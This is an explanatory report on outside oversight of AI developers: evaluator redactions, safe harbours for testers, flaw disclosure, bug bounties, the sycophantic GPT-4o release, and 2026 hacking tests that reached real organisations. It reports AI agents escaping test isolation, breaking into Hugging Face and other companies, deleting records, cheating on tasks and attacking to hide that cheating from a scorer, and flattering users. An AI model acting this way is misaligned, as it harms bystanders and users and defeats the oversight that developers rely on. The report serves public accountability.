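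Readers have much less information about the basis for METR's forecast. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these possible bottlenecks. The redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

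In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off and said the company was still weighing the arguments. He added that helping other companies go faster would worsen the danger METR was warning about.

This is a strong reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not to keep it from everyone outside METR and Anthropic. Anthropic could let a government institute or another evaluator examine the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether they agreed with METR. That would give the public a second opinion without releasing the evidence.

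### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

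The negotiators discussed preventing leaks to rivals by having employees watch the evaluators at work and by barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Neither measure would give a developer any control over the evaluators' conclusions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose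 whether it had made major redactions.

These replies are consistent with the control that the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval, but a company with a broad right to redact can control much of a report without a right to approve it. The monitoring review was also an exception to OpenAI's standard practice, because the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions in it.

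#### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system with three levels of access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators on the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. Those on the highest level also get access similar to an employee's, and have much the same publication rights as those on the middle level.

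METR has the highest level of access. Six of its staff can use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly as long as it does not reveal what was removed. The heavily redacted November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so it does not show how narrow redactions will be under the arrangement.

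SecureBio started on the lowest level, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when a company does not yet know whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it gives the evaluators with the weakest rights an extra reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its conditions for moving up a level and basing them on how evaluators handle confidential information, not on what they conclude.

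#### What Apollo accepted

Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provides for two public reports. One will cover what OpenAI's training rewarded, and the other will cover tests, internal use, and whether anyone could detect a model working against its developer. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

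OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. These terms are better for readers than those of the monitoring review.

The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can reasonably argue that an employee may misremember something or not know the whole story. But if a manager ignored a spoken warning, an employee's account may be the only evidence. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may have to do so without revealing what the employee said.

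A finding may be of little use if it appears after a model's release. Infobae found no announced date for Apollo's final report. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A contract could make publication timely by giving the developer a fixed number of days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish.

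### How to read a redacted report

METR has also reviewed redactions that Anthropic made to its own risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the public version of a report on sabotage by its models, and asked it to publish its opinion of the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and reasonable, and Anthropic followed its suggestion to add some details about how the models differ.

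Most readers never see the full version, but they can still ask these questions:

- **Could the developer have blocked the report or withdrawn from it?** If so, good news is weaker evidence, because a bad result might never have appeared.
- **Was the evaluator free to mention redactions?** The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the contract allowed one.
- **Does the report mark each redaction and give a specific reason?** Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote. METR agreed with the decisions to redact but not entirely with the labels. One passage that Anthropic had marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.
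- **Does the argument rely on evidence that was never in the report?** Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to review. It still relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave these out.
- **Which conclusions would survive without the hidden evidence?** Check each one separately, since a report may support an estimate of past progress much better than a forecast.
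- **Who chose the dates, questions and data?** Look for events just outside the chosen period, and for statements that the evaluator accepted on the developer's word.
- **What does the evaluator still need from the developer?** Free credits, future access and a hoped-for promotion all count, even if the evaluator takes no fee.
- **Has anyone else seen the full version?** A second evaluator or a government body that has read it can say whether the public version is fair.

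## Testing a system without the developer's permission

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model without asking its developer. These testers choose what to study and don't need approval to publish their results, but the developer can close their accounts or, in some circumstances, sue them. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from these penalties. Many software companies promise this protection to people who look for security flaws, but AI developers have been slower to extend it to people who test how a model behaves.

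### What invited tests leave out

Invited evaluators work under contracts, and the developer usually decides who gets one and what it covers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programmes. Applicants without connections might never get a reply. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

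Uninvited researchers have found flaws that matter to developers too, including weaknesses in languages with little training text and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. They can also ask questions that a developer would rather avoid. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney uninvited found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", and a company facing copyright claims has little reason to commission that test.

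### What an uninvited tester risks

The most immediate risk is losing the account, along with access for any other projects that need it. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues also knew of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspending accounts during public-interest research.

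Testers may also break the terms of service. In 2024, the terms of most popular systems prohibited jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Someone who checked whether the safeguards worked could therefore be in breach of contract.

Researchers who test a system without permission also risk being sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond what they have permission to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. Lawyers disagree about how far these laws apply to attacks on AI models, but the risk of a lawsuit is enough to worry a researcher who can't afford a legal defence. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into the model amounted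 to hacking.

Fear of these penalties leads some researchers to choose milder topics, or to wait and see what happens to whoever goes first. Many have worked on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run on their own computers without risking an account suspension. A model may therefore have few published flaws because few people were willing to test it.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when enforcing rules against them. The researchers found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at the other four.

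Some of the seven companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to judge fairly.

The paper proposed two separate protections because a promise not to sue does nothing to stop an account ban.

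- Under the **legal safe harbour**, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms that forbade it, and make no claim under Section 1201. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.
- Under the **technical safe harbour**, a developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

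A developer can waive only its own claims, so its promises to testers do not protect them from criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but its definition of that research covers security flaws, not every kind of bad behaviour by a model.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the paper's authors still found the wording unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the paper's proposal. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same authors, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

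### What developers accept in 2026

Developers now have more formal ways to receive reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including four run for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Reporting channel | What it accepts | Can the tester stay anonymous? | Does it allow publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through the HackerOne platform | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Yes | Yes |
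| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities, including three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through the Bugcrowd platform | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | No | No provision found |

Many AI researchers did not know that the Anthropic and OpenAI channels existed. Google sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere, and at OpenAI more than one channel can cover the same problem. The most serious jailbreaks are universal ones, which defeat Claude's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic also pays for these, but only through an invite-only programme, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

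A company that accepts reports of flaws does not necessarily permit people to look for them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Among policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% contained some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention them. But many of these policies exclude jailbreaks, so the safe harbour may not protect a tester who attempts one.

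Some researcher programmes, such as OpenAI's for biologists, do not reduce the developer's power. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers to publish explicit permission for testing and to promise not to retaliate against people who found flaws. Before starting, a tester should check whether the current terms allow attempts to get past safeguards, whether they protect testers from account bans as well as lawsuits, and who decides what counts as good faith.

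### From finding a flaw to publishing it

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors to bring this practice from software security to AI. For example, a tester who finds a request that makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice in 12 out of 200 attempts would tell the chatbot's developer before publishing the finding.

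1. **Record the flaw.** The tester notes the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. The report should say how often the flaw appears, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Here the rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 10%. Developers also want to know the exact model version and whether the tester used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name.
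2. **Report it to the developer.** A good channel lets the tester stay anonymous and still answer questions while the developer reproduces the flaw. Sexual images of children are an exception, since even keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime. Anyone who comes across them should follow the legal authorities' instructions and not attach them to an ordinary report.
3. **Agree on a waiting period.** The tester keeps the details confidential while the developer works on a fix, usually for 90 days. Without a deadline, a developer could bury the report by never finishing the repair.
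4. **Notify other developers with the same flaw.** The tester should do this at the start of the waiting period. If a second developer heard about the flaw on day 60, it would have only 30 days to fix it before publication.
5. **Publish.** The tester describes the flaw and, if possible, whether the fix worked. If the request fails in all of 200 new attempts, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, though it may not be zero. The tester can leave out the exact request if other systems are still vulnerable.

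The fourth step is the hardest for a tester to do alone. A method that works on one model often works on others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in their 2026 survey that developers passed reports to competitors. The 2025 proposal would create a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected, set the waiting period and handle requests for more time.

FLARE-AI is a more modest version that already exists as a demonstration. The tester fills in one form and can then send the report to dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI does not keep the reports on a central server, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had found before, and the designers changed the form in response. The designers have not yet measured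 whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What bug bounties pay for and forbid

A bug bounty pays people who report certain flaws. This gives researchers an incentive to look for them, but the developer decides which discoveries to pay for. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the companies they studied had bounties and another 16% had policies for accepting reports without payment.

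The companies most readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports about it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Ten of the 22 policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output accepted reports of it, as did one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

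Developers have some good reasons for these exclusions. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI pointed out that some problems can't be fixed directly, and Meta said that some can't be reproduced consistently. Paying for every false answer would overwhelm staff with reports. However, a jailbreak that affects only one session can still help that user plan an attack on someone else. Google partly addresses this by accepting reports of abuse risks through a separate channel.

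Bounty rules can bar people from certain countries, forbid tests that might damage a model, limit publication, or require testers to disclose when they used AI to write a report. Ten companies ran private programmes and showed the scope only to people they invited. Testers who want to publish should read these rules before accepting money.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. In early October 2026, it told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems and also notified the makers of the affected software, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty.

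Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. Cathedral said in a draft report obtained by the Washington Post that its agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, adds that the exposed data included business contacts at customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or users' conversations with Claude.

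The two sides cite different rules. Anthropic says its programme required Cathedral to disclose everything it did inside the systems, and that Cathedral did not. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it followed best practice in security research by accessing as little data as possible, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

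Cathedral's reply does not address Anthropic's main complaint, because a tester can open very few files and still leave some of its actions out of the report. Anthropic needs a full account to know which records to check and which access to close. But Anthropic has not publicly identified the activity it says Cathedral left out, so outsiders can't tell whether the omission was serious. A neutral expert could settle this by comparing Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's.

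The conditions that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 require testers who come across other people's data to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. How soon Cathedral stopped its agents after first seeing the salary details would therefore matter more than how many files it opened.

Both companies had a commercial interest in how the findings were presented. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, so an alarming report is good advertising, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request and thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

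Anthropic's response also deserves some credit. It says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. The monitoring limited the intrusion, but the agents had already reached sensitive records.

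The flaws were in products made by other companies. Anthropic can promise not to sue testers over its own systems, but it can't give them permission to test its suppliers' products. A company that offers a bounty should state whether suppliers' software is in scope and, if it is, which suppliers have agreed to the testing.

A similar case ended more quietly. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. That is a small sum for access to a leading developer's code, so researchers will need other reasons to report such flaws, including confidence that the company will treat them fairly.

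### Would a safe harbour shelter misuse?

Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon may type the same words as someone who wants to make one, and a developer that left both accounts open could help the second person make the weapon.

A legal safe harbour can largely avoid this problem because a court or other reviewer can apply its conditions after the testing. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and would require testers to show that they followed published rules. Someone who stole data, harmed users or hid a discovery to exploit it would lose the protection. Criminals would gain little from a safe harbour, and criminal law would still apply to them.

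Protecting researchers from account bans is harder, because a developer may have to act before it knows who the user is. The 2024 proposal offers two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the developer could trace. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by its own people. Alternatively, the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but let an independent reviewer restore those of genuine researchers.

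Advance approval suits tests of the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, where a mistaken exemption could be disastrous. But it can recreate the faults of invited testing if the developer approves only a few friendly organisations. For most other research, a quick appeal is better because it lets people without connections start work. The developer should not be able to overrule the reviewer. A deadline of a few days would stop a mistaken ban from ending a project.

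## Live tests on users and on people who never agreed

A live test is an experiment on real users that often gives different groups different versions of a system. People who use a chatbot may not know they are in one. Some live tests have also reached companies that had no part in the experiment, and these bystanders have even less say than users.

### How a live test picks a winner

The usual method is an A/B test. A company assigns a small share of its users at random to a new version, B, while the rest keep the current version, A. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their behaviour probably comes from the version they used. The company compares the groups on measures such as users' ratings or return visits, and usually releases the version that does better.

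Suppose 50,000 people try each version, and 60% of the A group and 61% of the B group come back the next day. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 tests, so B wins. But the company still doesn't know why people came back. B may have been more useful, or it may have flattered them. Someone who is growing dependent on the chatbot, or whose delusions it encourages, also counts as a success on this measure.

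A small test can easily miss rare harms too. If B seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm only about five people in the test and hardly change the averages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at the same rate a full release would harm about 50,000 of them. A company therefore has to look for serious harm directly, for example by testing how each version answers people in a crisis. It should also decide in advance which findings would rule out a version, however popular it was.

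### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

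The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

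OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times gave a more damaging account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), based on interviews with employees. It reported that users were more likely to return daily to the winning version, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem, but in both, OpenAI let the users' approval outweigh the testers' doubts.

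OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model" and called this the wrong decision, but did not say who made it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that person had read the testers' comments or was under pressure to increase ChatGPT's use.

OpenAI reversed the update fairly quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not working as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty update for up to five days.

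OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The first promise would have made the most difference in April, because it means a popular model can be stopped if testers have doubts about it. Asking for volunteers is fairer to users, but volunteers may be keener on AI or less vulnerable than the public, so their experience could be misleading.

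OpenAI's own experts had noticed something wrong with the model, and the company released it anyway. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggested that outside experts might have spotted the problem, but they would have helped only if OpenAI had been more willing to listen to them than to its own.

### The case for learning from gradual release

Developers can't predict everything that people will do with a model. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, and that it saw far less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the GPT-4o episode. A developer that first releases a model to 1% of users exposes fewer people to any fault than one that releases it to everyone at once.

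People may also judge experiments too harshly. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Many participants disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies, even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone. This objection is hard to justify when nobody knows which policy is better, since the experiment is how people would find out.

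These are good arguments for small tests that a company watches closely and can reverse. They do not justify completing the release of GPT-4o to all users within two days of starting it, despite the testers' doubts. Restoring an old model also can't undo the harm to a user who has stopped taking medicine or left a job on a chatbot's advice.

### What researchers owe the people they study

Academic researchers have long had to justify putting some people at risk for the benefit of others. They generally have four duties:

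- They obtain informed consent, which means explaining the study and its risks and letting people refuse.
- An ethics committee reviews the plan before the study starts.
- Participants can withdraw at any time without penalty.
- Researchers who have deceived participants debrief them afterwards by telling them what really happened.

Ethics committees can waive the requirement for consent if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise. Two well-known experiments on internet users tested the limits of these rules.

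#### Facebook's emotion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts.

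The effect was tiny, about one fewer positive word in every thousand. Kramer and colleagues argued that it still mattered because Facebook had so many users. The same argument applies to the risk, since a small average effect could include a larger one on a few people who were already depressed.

The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected the principles of consent and the right to opt out. The journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have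 to follow the federal rules. Facebook announced stricter internal reviews in October 2014.

#### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, an AI model first guessed the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent.

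The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They argued that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

The university's ethics commission had called the project exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice was to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The forum's moderators heard about the experiment only after it had ended, and complained. The university then gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

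The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without deceiving anyone on the forum. OpenAI took old discussions from r/changemyview, had models write replies, and showed the replies to paid evaluators. This method is less realistic because the evaluators were not defending their own opinions, but it greatly weakens the claim that deception was necessary.

| Duty | Facebook study | Zurich experiment | GPT-4o's A/B test |
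|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | General data policy only | None | General terms of use only |
| Ethics review | Cornell's board considered it outside its remit | Non-binding advice | OpenAI's own release checks |
| Right to withdraw | Stop using Facebook | None in practice, because people did not know | Stop using the model |
| Debriefing | A published paper two years later | A message to moderators afterwards | A public explanation after the reversal |

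### Which duties apply to a company

The main American rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply them more widely. A company that tests its own product with its own money usually has no legal duty to obtain research consent, seek an ethics review or debrief anyone. Medical products have separate rules, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all human research in the state.

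Other laws still apply. American companies may not deceive consumers about their products. In Europe, a company that uses personal data in a test must tell people how it uses the data and have a legal basis for using it, which can be something other than consent. The EU's AI Act generally requires informed consent for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, but not for every change to a chatbot.

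Companies could ask for volunteers whenever a test might plausibly affect people's mental health or important decisions, or involves deceiving them. Someone outside the product team should review such tests beforehand, and participants should be able to return to the old version and learn afterwards which one they had used. Asking for consent before every small change would be impractical and would teach people to click "yes" without reading.

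### Paid raters and red teamers

Raters and contracted red teamers do agree to take part, but some have little choice about the terms. Time magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) reported that workers for the company Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and other violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said it offered counselling, but workers said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to work quickly made them rare.

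Similar work has made people seriously ill. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, so they may not have been typical of all moderators, but the number is large enough to show that the danger is real. Red teamers face an additional strain because they may have to spend hours playing an abuser or a terrorist.

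There is still little research on remedies. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested two on people reviewing content for Google. Showing images in black and white improved the reviewers' mood, while blurring the images completely made the work difficult. Neither change helps people who read text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) suggests that red teamers borrow methods from other professions, such as the routines actors use to leave a role behind. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has yet shown how well they work for red teamers.

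Developers can act on pay and confidentiality without waiting for more research. They can write a minimum wage into contracts with suppliers, pay for breaks and counselling, and let workers refuse the worst material without losing income. Confidentiality agreements should let workers discuss their experiences with doctors, lawyers and labour inspectors.

### When tests reach bystanders

In some of the most serious tests, which involve no users, developers measure how well models can hack. They switch off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. In 2026, several of these tests led to attacks on real organisations.

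#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a hacking test that was supposed to keep them offline. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, whose investigation covered only dates that OpenAI had set, counted about 700 agents that took part (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

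Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found that login details the agents had taken matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By the time OpenAI recognised its role, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

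OpenAI could have known much earlier. It acknowledged in its technical report that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not grasp the significance of the messages.

The test also encouraged the agents to look for ways around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already got the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face to find out how to hide this from the automated scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

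OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they may work less well against a different one.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three attacks, and the company disclosed a fourth in September.

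- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained several hundred rows of data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, including one at a security company.
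- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Irregular, an outside partner that tests models' hacking ability, built all four tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, neither company had made sure that the tests were offline. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests live could have revealed the problem sooner.

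Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the first three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks. It has since notified everyone affected, but it did not discover the January attack until August.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. The early report was still worthwhile, because victims need to secure their systems immediately but can wait for a full explanation of the models' behaviour.

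#### Meta, Google and others

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring such tests live.

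Google's Gemini entered three organisations' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests. Irregular told Google in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google made sure the three organisations knew, as one of its vice presidents said in Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. It did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked in September.

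Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, noted Google's explanation that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that the target was real. The model seems to have behaved better than some others. But the company responsible for an intrusion is badly placed to judge whether it was harmless, and other developers could have learned from the case two months earlier.

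Government testers have made similar mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking test in late July. In 19 of 122 attempts, the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one agent sent emails under false names to maintainers of a piece of software. The institute reported that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real harm.

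Some victims learned of incidents only because outsiders investigated. Willison's log includes two reports by outside researchers, who found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software library RubyGems in May and exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. Volunteers maintain many such sites and may not have the time or money for such a search.

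#### Approval, isolation and notification

The public does not know who approved any of the four companies' tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack, but this oversight came after the damage.

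| Developer | What it assumed about isolation | What checks it made | How victims found out |
|---|---|---|---|
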